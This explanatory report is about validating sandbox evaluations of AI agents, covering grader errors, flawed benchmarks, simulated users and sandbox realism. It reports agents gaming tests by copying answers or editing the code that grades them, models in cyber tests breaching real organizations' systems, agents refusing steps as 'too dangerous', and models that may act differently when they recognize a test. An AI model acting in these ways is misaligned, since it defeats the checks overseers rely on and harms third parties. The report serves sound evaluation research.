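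A higher level of evidence can also weaken the case for release. The coding agent's sandbox rate was 0.2%, with an interval reaching 0.44%, which was within the company's limit of 0.5%. Suppose an earlier version worked for months with engineers approving each step, and proposed an unrequested destructive action in 0.45% of its logged tasks. That version's rate in the sandbox is 0.3%. If the sandbox understates the new agent's rate by the same factor of 1.5, the best estimate rises to 0.3%, still within the limit, but the upper end of the interval rises to 0.66%, which exceeds it.

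### Matching the evidence to the risk

No formula converts model risk into a required level. FDA decides case by case, and NASA leaves the decision to project managers and its technical authority, who consider how critical the decision is and how far the system has developed. As a starting point, Levels A and B may be enough for a low-risk decision, such as which of two prototypes to develop further. A medium-risk decision needs Level C on the tasks that make up most of the work. For a high-risk decision, the developer should have Level D where earlier deployments exist, and should commit to a forecast and later check it.

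These requirements apply to claims about a rate or a threshold. Evaluators do not need these comparisons to show that a behavior can occur. To rank two versions of an agent, they need only evidence that the sandbox results correctly reflect differences between agents.

The coding agent's model risk is medium to high, so its owner should at least rerun tasks on copies of real projects. If the owner has no logs from an earlier version, they can get some evidence by releasing the agent in stages. They could forecast the rate for 20 engineers who keep approving each step, compare the forecast with what happens, and only then extend the release. Staging does not help when a single failure would be catastrophic, and these highest-risk cases also have the weakest evidence available.

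Pathmanathan and colleagues mention a more gradual approach from medicine, in which researchers combine a simulated trial with a real one and give the simulated results more weight the better the two agree. A developer could combine sandbox and pilot results in the same way. It should then avoid counting the pilot twice, since the same data lower the model risk and, as the comparator, raise the level of validation. Faulty pilot records would eliminate both benefits.

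### How good the comparator has to be

NASA describes two ways in which faulty comparator data (the data a simulation is checked against) can mislead engineers. If the simulation is right and the data are wrong, the two disagree, and engineers may reject a sound simulation or adjust it to fit the bad data. If both are wrong, they can agree closely, which NASA considers more dangerous because nobody has a reason to look further. Its handbook treats agreement as impossible when only one of the two is wrong, but when the comparison is between single rates, they can match by luck.

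In the coding example, suppose the sandbox's grader and the company's production logs both count files the agent deletes but not files it overwrites. Both give a rate of 0.2%, so the company concludes that its sandbox is accurate, although the agent destroys work in 0.6% of tasks.

Such faults are likely because people rarely collect operating data for validation. NASA notes that engineers install most instruments to keep a system running safely, and that a slow sensor can miss a brief change. The smart-home trials had the same weakness because they checked the lights after they had settled. Logs of AI agents usually exist for billing and troubleshooting. They may show that the agent deleted a folder but not whether the user had asked it to, and complaints cover only the failures that someone noticed.

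*Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents* lists the aspects of a comparison that analysts are asked to grade under V&V 40: the comparator's samples and test conditions, whether the simulation and test had equivalent inputs, and how closely their outputs agree. Sample size is the easiest of these to underestimate. If the real rate of destructive actions were 1%, twice the company's limit, a pilot of 200 coding tasks would still have about a 13% chance of showing none.

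Small samples also make it too easy to find agreement. NASA requires, as a minimum, that the uncertainty ranges of the simulation and the data overlap. If no events occur in 200 tasks, the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 1.8%. This overlaps with the sandbox's interval, but it would also overlap if the sandbox rate were 1.5%. A developer should therefore decide how large a difference is acceptable and collect enough data to detect a difference of that size.

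Validation evidence must also connect what an evaluation measures to the outcome of interest. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe a simulated trial of a device for treating aneurysms, in which researchers computed the speed of blood flow and counted a reduction of more than 35% as a successful treatment. Accurate flow predictions alone would not show that the aneurysms close. Similarly, an evaluator who measures how often an agent opens a malicious link needs separate evidence to say how often data would be stolen.

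To guard against these errors, NASA recommends that the people who build the simulation and those who collect the data explain their methods to each other fully, but share no results until each side has checked its own. For the coding agent, the sandbox team and the engineers who review the logs would first agree on what counts as a destructive action, including overwritten files. They would then count separately and compare totals only after both had finished.

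## Checking that the sandbox and its scoring work as intended

Careful counting in both the sandbox and deployment is of little use if many of the sandbox's tasks are impossible or its grader is wrong. Researchers can find these faults by checking the tasks and grader before there is any deployment data. Such checks are worthwhile because, since 2025, researchers auditing widely used tests of AI agents have found scores that were wrong by tens of percentage points.

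### A checklist in order

| Check | How a fault shows in the data | Usual effect on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tasks are solvable and correctly specified | Every agent fails a task, or strong agents fail it more often than weak ones; an agent that does nothing passes | Too low if the task is impossible, too high if doing nothing counts as success |
| 2. The answer has not leaked | Agents succeed in very few steps, or solve hard tasks while failing easy ones | Too high |
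| 3. Tools behave as documented | The same error message recurs across unrelated tasks | Too low |
| 4. The network boundary is where the designers think it is | Network records contain connections to outside addresses | Too high if the agent finds answers online; it may also harm real systems |
| 5. Runs can be repeated | The score moves when evaluators rerun the same agent | Either way |
| 6. The grader agrees with qualified people | People who read a sample of runs reach different verdicts | Either way |
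| 7. Infrastructure failures do not count as the agent's failures | Failures cluster around crashes, time limits or one machine | Too low |

Evaluators should start with the first check, because failing an early check can make later ones meaningless. For example, if a task has no right answer, nobody can tell whether the grader scored it correctly.

The last column concerns the share of tasks an agent completes, but a flaw in the sandbox can affect the rate of violations differently. If the delete command in a coding sandbox is broken, the agent completes fewer tasks but also destroys fewer files, so it looks both less capable and safer than it is. Underestimating the success rate is more dangerous when a developer wants to show that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks, while overestimating it is more dangerous when a company is about to rely on the agent's work.

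### Reading the run logs

Most of these faults don't show in the final score, and evaluators find them mainly by reading logs. A complete log contains the agent's instructions and tools, each action and the response to it, and the final submission with its grade. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that agent evaluations aren't credible without log analysis, because a pass or fail doesn't show how the agent reached that result. In the cases it collects, some agents passed by copying answers from a published dataset or altering the code that scored them. Others failed because a tool was missing or the grading was too strict. In one test, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, which led evaluators to underestimate a model's accuracy by 17%.

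Nobody can read every log of a large test, so *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends sampling some runs at random and others because they look odd, such as runs that hit a limit, passed in unusually few steps, or ended differently from other attempts at the same task. It describes a cybersecurity test of 40 tasks, each run ten times, in which performance was unexpectedly low. In some of the logs, the agent had declined steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped partway. The scoring counted these refusals as failures, so it did not distinguish refusal from inability. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found only some of the refusals, because models phrase them in many ways.

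Evaluators therefore also use AI models to read logs. These models may be unreliable too, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one specified behavior in a finished log is easier than acting well over thousands of steps. Their results partly support this. They had two models look for faulty tasks in the airline part of τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. Judged against the researchers' own reading, the models found 92% and 96% of the faulty tasks, but 34% and 27% of the tasks they flagged were sound. That is good enough for a first screening if people check the flagged tasks.

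The researchers concluded that 25 of the 50 airline tasks were faulty. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. The 13 AI models tested had completed an average of 20.8% of the tasks on all five attempts. With the faulty tasks removed, the average was 40.0%.

It is hard to know how much of that increase to accept. The removed tasks had contributed almost nothing to the average, so removing a task that was hard but fair would also have raised it. A team at Amazon that examined the same 50 tasks disagreed about nine of them. The procedure also covered only failed runs, so it could not find tasks that agents had passed undeservedly. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) had already reported many such tasks in the same test.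 In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as changing a non-changeable ticket, and an agent that does nothing passes because the grader accepts any run that leaves the database unchanged.

### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

Zhu and colleagues built the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from such cases. It separates two questions: whether an agent can complete a task only if it has the skill in question, and whether the grader recognizes completion. They applied it to ten widely used tests. Seven had faults in the tasks, seven had faults in the grading, and all ten fell short in how they reported results. Some of the errors were very large:

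| Test | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (adding software features) | The agent can overwrite the files that grade it | 100% is possible without solving a task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | The grader tries too narrow a range of inputs | About 31 points too high |
| OSWorld (office work on a computer), browser tasks | Websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

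The researchers also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications. They became suspicious because agents succeeded at one type of attack in every trial, and they found a shortcut that let agents pass without carrying out the attack. Evaluators should check a perfect success rate as carefully as they would check a task that no agent can pass.

Flawed grading can also make agents look worse than they are. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, each graded by running hidden tests on the agent's fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the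 task did not specify, such as a function's name, and so rejected working fixes. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

The roughly 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the full set. An agent that solved none of them could score at most about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them included details from the software's later release notes, which suggests that it had seen the solution in training. Errors in the tests lowered scores while leaked answers raised them, so nobody could tell what a small improvement meant.

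OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the new test's 731 tasks were broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so they would have missed any broken task that the filter missed.

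An answer can also leak during the run, and evaluators can measure the effect by closing the leak and testing again. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, audited runs of the model Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-Bench Pro and found that in 63% of its successes, the model had retrieved the published fix instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed the projects' version histories and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Striking out every success that involved a retrieved fix would have lowered the score to about 32%, a severe underestimate, because the model could evidently solve most of those tasks unaided.

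It is better to prevent the agent from accessing the answers from the start. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published research methods, isolates the agent from the test data. A second agent computes the score with standard code, so the first cannot grade its own work.

### Tools and the network boundary

Broken tools produce error messages, so they are easier to find than a fault in the network boundary, which can go unnoticed for months. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which tool errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and another in which installing missing software packages raised performance by 10%.

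In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. In six of these runs, models reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models' instructions stated that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the machines had a live connection, after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. Neither company noticed until the review, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

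Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had reached a real website from a misconfigured environment at Irregular. The OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also names models from Meta. In another incident that summer, at the UK AI Security Institute, the evaluators had deliberately enabled internet access.

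Random sampling of logs would probably have missed the problem. A reader of 1,000 of Anthropic's runs would have had about a 4% chance of finding one of the six. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in a run and often hundreds of steps in. Ordinary security monitoring was little help, because an agent in a hacking test is supposed to do things that look like an attack.

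Testing the boundary directly is more reliable. Before each batch of runs, evaluators can try to reach an outside address from every machine the agent might use, including those it is meant to break into. They can also set the test to stop at the first unexpected connection. When two organizations are involved, both should work from the same written description of what is connected to what. Evaluators also need to check that invented names don't match real ones, since one of Irregular's fictional companies shared its name with a real website. Irregular now recommends repeating that check before each run, because people keep registering new domains.

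### Repeated runs and crashed runs

An agent may take different steps each time it attempts a task, so a score from a single run is partly luck. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they chose. The scores still varied when they turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its words.

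Hardware can also affect an agent's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found a 6-point gap on one coding test between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. A developer comparing two versions of an agent should therefore run both several times on identical machines.

The sandbox also has to stay the same. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a successor to OSWorld with 108 much longer tasks, fixes the tasks, websites and software in each numbered release. It treats scores as comparable only within the same release.

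If a server crashes during a task, counting the run as a failure makes the agent's score too low. Dropping the run can bias the score in either direction, because the runs that crash may be unusually long or difficult. Epoch AI, a research organization, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for two of its models because of infrastructure problems. The 23 missing problems leave the score on the full set uncertain by up to 4.6 percentage points. Evaluators should rerun crashed tasks where they can, and otherwise report how many they left out.

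Crashed runs need more careful handling when the test is about destructive actions. An agent that deletes the wrong system file may crash the machine, so discarding all crashed runs could remove the worst violations.

### Comparing the grader with people

A grader should examine what the agent did rather than rely on what it reports. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, and the grader should check whether the database contains a reservation. A program can do that, but evaluators need a person or an AI judge to assess whether an email was appropriate.

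*OSWORLD 2.0* limited its AI judge to yes-or-no questions that make up 11.53% of the total score. To validate the judge, the paper compared four candidate models' decisions with human labels for three states of the computer from each of 20 tasks. The models agreed with the people on 93.0% to 98.5% of the decisions. The paper separately tested the models that play the user, and people judged between 95.8% and 100% of their replies reasonable. This shows that the simulated users work as designed, though real users might reply differently.

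These are good results, but scores can still be wrong even when the judge is accurate. The developers also analyzed runs from four agents with the help of an AI model and human checkers. They saw signs that the environment or the scoring might not have recorded the agent's work correctly in 31% to 43% of runs, depending on the agent.

People should review failed runs as well as passing ones. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, asked software maintainers whether they would accept AI-written fixes that had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified. Because engineers had already vetted the tests, METR assumed that the maintainers would reject every fix that had failed them. OpenAI's audit, published two weeks earlier, gives reason to doubt that assumption.

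An overall agreement rate also doesn't show whether the grader's errors are false positives or false negatives, which matters a great deal when the behavior of interest is rare.

### Correcting a rate for the grader's errors

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula from 1978 for estimating how common something is from an imperfect test. Applied to violations, it reads:

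true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The detection rate is the share of real violations that the grader flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags.

In a hypothetical example, a coding agent takes an unapproved destructive action in 20 of 10,000 runs, or 0.2%. The grader misses 10% of these and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs.

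| | Runs | Flagged by the grader |
|---|---|---|
| With a destructive action | 20 | 18 |
| Harmless | 9,980 | about 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 118 |

The grader's raw figure is 1.18%, almost six times the true rate, so a company with a limit of 0.5% would reject an agent that is well within it. Applying the formula gives the true rate of about 0.2%, from (1.18% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%).

There are 499 harmless runs for every destructive one, so even a small error rate on the harmless runs produces more false flags than there are violations. When the behavior is common, missed violations outnumber false flags, so the same grader would report 27.7% if the true rate were 30%. Lee and colleagues show that imperfect graders generally overstate low rates and understate high ones. For this grader, the switch happens at a true rate of about 9%.

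The correction depends on how accurately the grader's error rates are estimated. Suppose the company estimated the false-positive rate by having people review 500 harmless runs, of which the grader had flagged five. The 95% interval for that rate is roughly 0.3% to 2.3%. Across that range, the corrected rate of destructive actions varies from zero to nearly 1%, so the company still can't tell whether the agent meets the limit.

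*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI model to decide which of 65,704 pairs of review comments were similar, and checked the model's judgments on 164 pairs. The model wrongly labeled 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. That rate may be adequate for measuring a common feature, but if a behavior occurs in only 0.2% of runs, false positives would far outnumber real cases.

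The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates stay constant. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that evaluators can reuse error-rate estimates across AI models only if the grader treats the models alike. A new agent that deletes files with a script instead of a simple command might be harder to grade, so evaluators should check the grader again when the agent changes.

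For rare behavior, it is usually better to have people read every flagged run. In the example, they would read 118 logs and confirm 18 violations, so the false-positive rate would no longer matter. Dividing 18 by the 90% detection rate gives the correct total of 20. A company whose grader flagged only 6 of 3,000 runs has good reason to read all six, since a false-positive rate of just 0.1% would account for three of them.

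The company still needs to know how many violations the grader misses. It can find out by running the grader on logs in which people have confirmed a destructive action, or on logs of destructive actions it staged itself. These logs should include every type of violation the company cares about, including overwritten files as well as deleted ones.

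## Comparing the sandbox with the setting of deployment

Even a sandbox with solvable tasks, working tools and an accurate grader can differ from deployment in ways that change what the agent does. Evaluators cannot remove every difference, and many probably have little effect. They need to find the few that could change the decision.

### Listing the differences

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from robotics, where researchers have long trained robots in simulation and then seen them do worse in reality. The paper defines an agent's gap as its result in simulation minus its result in the real setting, on the same measure. If a coding agent takes destructive actions in 0.2% of sandbox tasks and 0.6% of real ones, the gap is −0.4 percentage points.

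They trace the gap to four parts of an agent's loop. Observations are what the agent reads, such as requests, files and tool descriptions. Actions are the steps its tools and permissions allow. Transitions are how the world responds to an action, including timeouts, users' replies and safeguards that block a command. Rewards are what makes an outcome good or bad, including the money and time spent. In a sandbox, the reward is usually whatever the grader counts, and nobody loses real work or money.

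Some differences, such as a different scaffold or a larger computing budget that lets the model reason for longer, do not fit this scheme because they change the agent being tested. Task length affects all four parts because small differences have more chances to add up in a longer task.

### The importance table

Engineers rank such differences in a phenomena identification and ranking table. Nuclear engineers developed the method in the 1980s for simulations of reactor accidents, because they could not study every physical process in equal detail. Each feature gets a row with two ratings, one for how much it could affect the result and one for how well anyone understands that effect.

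The table below applies the method to the invented coding agent and its unapproved destructive actions. The ratings are also invented.

| Feature | In the sandbox | In deployment | Likely effect | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool failures | Almost none | Timeouts and half-finished operations | High | Poor |
| Users' responses | A language model answers every question at once | Engineers answer late, briefly or not at all | High | Poor |
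| Consequences | None | Engineers lose work | Possibly high | Poor |
| Task length | About 20 steps | Up to 300 steps | High | Partial |
| Observations | Clear requests, tidy projects | Vague requests, outdated notes | High | Partial |
| Available tools | 12 | 40, some with similar names | Medium | Partial |
| Safeguards | None | A filter blocks some dangerous commands | Medium | Good |
| Permissions | Fixed | The same, unless an engineer grants more | Medium | Good |
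| Computing budget | 30 minutes per task | No fixed limit | Low | Partial |
| Scaffold | Release version | Release version | Low | Good |

The company should start with features that could have a large effect and that it understands poorly. It can often correct for a feature it understands well. For example, it could run the destructive commands from the sandbox through the deployed filter and count how many get past. It should also consider the direction of the error, since leaving out the filter makes the agent look more dangerous than it will be, while leaving out tool failures may make it look safer.

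Good matches on most rows cannot make up for a bad match on a row that matters. Singh and colleagues propose a weakest-link rule, under which a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. For example, a claim about an agent's daytime work needs evidence about users' replies, but a claim about its overnight work does not if nobody will be there to answer its questions.

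### Changing one feature at a time

The ratings are guesses until someone tests them. The company can run the same tasks twice with the same agent and grader, for instance once with reliable tools and once with a timeout on one command in twenty. If the rate of destructive actions changes, the sandbox has to reproduce how often real commands time out. If the rate stays the same, the company can lower the rating, provided the test was large enough to detect a change.

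That condition is hard to meet when the behavior is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.2% to 0.4%, the company would need about 12,000 runs of each version. It could instead count something more common, such as attempts to delete any file, but it would need evidence that the rate of those attempts changes with the rate of destructive ones.

Holding everything else fixed also takes more care than it seems to. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (Verma, Cilio et al., 2026) compared two simulations of one robot workstation and used a program to check nine settings in the logs before accepting a run. The program rejected six complete runs in which the simulated camera was at the wrong height, a mistake that the scores alone would not have revealed.

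Such tests can still miss failures that appear only in combination. An agent may handle timeouts safely when its instructions are clear, and vague instructions safely when commands work, but if it faces both, it might delete a half-finished copy that turns out to be the only one. Liu and colleagues consider tests of realistic combinations the most important open problem in benchmarking these gaps. Nobody can test every combination, so evaluators should choose pairs from the top of the importance table that tend to occur together.

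### How much typical disturbances change the result

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, ran many tests of this kind on agents that use software tools. They took 199 short tasks from five existing benchmarks and altered them in 22 ways, producing 3,522 new versions. They compared how 21 AI models performed on the original and altered tasks.

| Part altered | Example | Typical drop in success |
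|---|---|---|
| Observations | Typing errors or a reworded request | Under 5 points |
| Actions | A second tool with the same name but the wrong inputs | 10 to 20 points |
| Transitions | The first tool call returns a timeout or a server error | About 30 points |
| Information relevant to rewards | The user wants the cheapest option, and a costlier tool has a name that suggests it is cheap | About 40 points |

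Larger models were not reliably more robust. In one family, the drop after a tool error rose from about 30 points for the 8-billion-parameter version to 40 points for the 32-billion-parameter version. Most of the models were small, and the best-known commercial one, OpenAI's o4-mini, was far behind the leading models by late 2026, so the figures may not hold for those models.

The drops measure how sensitive a model is to each alteration, but an importance table also needs to include how often each one occurs in deployment. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues made the first tool call fail in every transition test so that they could compare models fairly. If tools fail in 2% of real tasks, a 30-point drop lowers overall success by 0.6 points. If half of all requests contain typing errors, and those errors lower success on those requests by 4 points, the overall loss is 2 points, more than three times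 as much. The researchers linked each kind of alteration to a fault reported by software developers or to a published study, which shows that such faults occur but not how often a given company will encounter them.

A drop in success is also different from a rise in violations. After a tool error, an agent earned credit if it retried the correct call but not if it stopped and reported the problem, even when it received an invalid-credentials error. In a real company, stopping might be the right response, and an agent that persists might be more likely to do damage.

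The effect of altered observations depends on what is altered. It was small when the researchers changed spelling and wording, but they did not change the language. Liu and colleagues report a study in which five models received requests in several languages while the tools still expected English values. When the requests changed from English to Chinese, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in its inputs in Chinese. All five made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, although they had probably seen far less Igbo in training, which suggests that unfamiliarity with a language was not the main cause. A company that rated "observations" as a single low-risk feature because typing errors do little harm would have missed this problem.

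Canned error messages are easy to produce and repeatable, but they cover only faults that someone thought of in advance. A language model can instead simulate the tools' responses. ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues presented in 2023, was an influential early system of this kind. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures it identified would be valid in the real world. Such a review can identify false alarms, but it cannot show how many real failures the emulation missed.

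### Simulated and human users

Simulated users are easier to check than most parts of a sandbox, because researchers can safely replace them with people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this with τ-bench, the customer-service test that turned out to contain many faulty tasks. They had 451 people play the customer in its 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models playing the same role. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

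The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, reaching up to 77.8%. The simulated customers tended to be polite, give all their details at the start and tolerate the agent's mistakes. Short messages made up 29% of what people wrote and 1% of what GPT-4o wrote. Some tasks were faulty, but they were the same for people and simulators. A more important limit is that the people were also a substitute for real customers, since they were paid to play a role and had no money or travel plans at stake.

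The people also disagreed with the automatic grader. They considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the grader had failed, and only a partial success or a failure in 33% of those it had passed. Liu and colleagues would call this a difference in rewards. The people weren't necessarily right, because a customer can't see the database and may be pleased with a refund that the company's policy forbids.

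*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found opposite errors on hard and moderately difficult tasks, which largely canceled out in the average. It used 18 τ-bench tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, on which the agent's success rate with simulated customers ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%. With people in the United States, the average was 45.2%, a difference of about 5 points. But the size of the difference at each level averaged 15.1 points. On the tasks that the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On those where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

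Chance may account for part of this pattern. The researchers assigned the levels from five simulated runs per task, and an agent that completes a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five. Such a task would probably seem easier in a later test, even with the same simulated customer. Repeating the simulated runs after choosing the tasks would show how much of the difference is due to the people.

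The simulation also represented some people better than others. Among American participants, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation's average error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. A company therefore needs to know who its users are to judge how well a simulated user represents them.

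Researchers disagree about how to interpret results from simulated users that lower an agent's success rate. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes work by Naous and colleagues, who trained models on real conversations to play users. Assistants did substantially worse with these models, and the survey takes this as evidence that tests with cooperative simulators had missed weaknesses. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested one such model, UserLM-8B, and found that the agent did worse with it than with people. They attribute this to the model's trouble following complex role-playing instructions; for example, it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. A simulated user that is harder for the agent is therefore not necessarily more accurate, and evaluators can only check its accuracy by comparing it with people.

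Measuring whether a simulated user is good enough is also difficult. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into a simulated user, such as approving broken work, forgetting its requirements or favoring one agent. They then checked whether four published sets of quality measures gave the faulty versions lower scores. Two sets detected six of the ten faults, one detected five and one detected none. Some combined scores even rose when the simulated user approved broken work.

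The researchers' own set of measures detected all ten faults, but they had designed both the faults and the measures. One part of the set, the comparison with human averages, was also misleading. The unspoiled simulated user wrote more messages than real people do, so cutting its conversations short brought its behavior closer to the human averages. A company that checked only those averages would have preferred a simulated user that leaves before inspecting the work.

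In a comparison of six simulated users on 351 real sessions, one best reproduced the ranking of agents and another behaved most like the original users. A company choosing between two agents might reasonably prefer the first, but the second is the better choice for learning how agents cope with impatient or forgetful users.

### Whether more realism helps

When a sandbox differs from deployment in an important way, the obvious response is to make the sandbox more realistic. Studies of robots offer some of the clearest evidence on when that works, because researchers can run the same task in a real room and in a simulated copy of it.

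*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) tested nine navigation programs in a real laboratory and in a simulated replica made from a scan of it. With the simulator's settings from a 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, where 1 would be perfect. This was mainly because simulated robots slid along walls when they hit them. The programs had learned to use this to take shortcuts, but a real robot stops when it hits a wall. The researchers raised the correlation to 0.844 by changing a few settings. They had searched for the settings that gave the highest correlation, so it may be lower for new programs.

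Kadian and colleagues argue that people should judge simulators mainly by how well they predict real-world performance, rather than by how real they look or how detailed their physics is. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) takes a similar view in its study of robots controlled by models that process images and language. It checks whether a simulator preserves the control programs' success rates, their ranking, and the conditions under which they fail.

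In one case, a less detailed simulation gave better results. Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sim2Real*, trained navigation programs for four-legged robots in two kinds of simulation. One calculated the forces on the robot's joints, while the other moved the robot directly to where the program's command would take it. On a real robot, the programs trained in the simpler kind succeeded in all 15 runs. Those trained with detailed physics succeeded in 40% of runs with one simulator and about two-thirds with another.

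This result is about training, so it does not show that a crude sandbox is better for testing. The researchers give two reasons for the result. First, the simple simulation ran much faster, which gave the programs about ten times as much experience, but a finished agent gains nothing from a faster test. Second, the detailed physics contained errors, and the programs adapted to them. This reason is more relevant to evaluators, because extra detail in a test can also be wrong, and an agent may respond to the error. Truong and colleagues add that some tasks, such as handling objects with a robotic hand, do need accurate physics.

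The robot workstation that Verma and colleagues studied is such a case, and making the simulation more realistic appears to have helped. They simulated the workstation twice, once with a standard recipe and once with more accurate objects, physics and surroundings, and compared both versions with 200 real trials. Two control programs each attempted five tasks, such as stacking bowls. The average error in the simulated scores was 17.54 percentage points in the standard version and 6.97 in the more accurate one. The correlation with the real scores rose from 0.51 to 0.90, but with only ten pairs of task and program, that increase could be due to chance.

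Because the researchers changed the objects, physics and surroundings together, nobody can tell which change mattered. One plausible factor is that the standard recipe treated the hollows of bowls and mugs as solid, which would make bowls hard to stack. The researchers' employer, Kaedim, developed the more accurate method and paid for the real trials, although an outside company ran and graded them.

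Appearance can also matter when the system relies on it. *PolaRiS* (2025) found that removing surface textures from simulated scenes weakened the agreement between simulated results and those from real robots, which steer by camera, but it concluded that visual quality was not the only cause of good agreement. These studies suggest that realism helps when it corrects something the agent uses or runs into, such as a wall, a hollow bowl or a camera image. For the coding agent, this might mean putting more effort into simulating a copy command that fails halfway than into making a simulated colleague's small talk lifelike.

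Making a sandbox more realistic can make its predictions worse. Zhou, Sun and colleagues rewrote the instructions of one simulated customer to make it behave more like the people they had studied. Some of its habits became more like theirs, but on the 50 tasks tested, the average error in the agent's predicted success rate grew from 18 to 29 percentage points. The experiment was small, and better instructions might improve the predictions, but the result shows why evaluators should repeat the comparison with real data each time they make a sandbox more realistic.

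## Testing whether the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test

Even with better tools, tasks and simulated users, an evaluation can still be inaccurate if the agent recognizes the test and acts differently because of it. An implant cannot do that, and the nearest precedent in engineering is Volkswagen's emissions fraud. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that the company had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and to run their full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers had written that rule into the software, where others could look for it, but if an AI model treats tests differently, the difference usually arose in training and nobody can find it by reading code.

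Test recognition also weakens some validation evidence. If the coding agent takes destructive actions equally often in the sandbox and on full copies of real projects, the rates may match because it recognized both as tests. Comparing them with the rate in deployment would reveal the difference in behavior, but only once the agent is in use.

### Detecting a test, mentioning it and acting on it

People use "evaluation awareness" for three different measurements:

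| Measurement | How evaluators make it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | They ask the model whether a situation is a test | Whether the model considers this when nobody asks |
| Mention | They search the model's reasoning for statements that it is in a test | Whether it also recognizes tests without saying so |
| Effect on behavior | They compare what the model does with and without recognition, keeping everything else the same | Whether the effect is the same in other scenarios |

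Recognizing a test directly biases a sandbox result only if it changes the model's behavior. If a model identifies every test but acts the same way regardless, recognition doesn't make the prediction less accurate.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, below the human baseline of 0.92. Models and people both found tests easier to spot in agent tasks than in chat. Current models are far more capable, so 0.83 probably understates how well they can detect tests.

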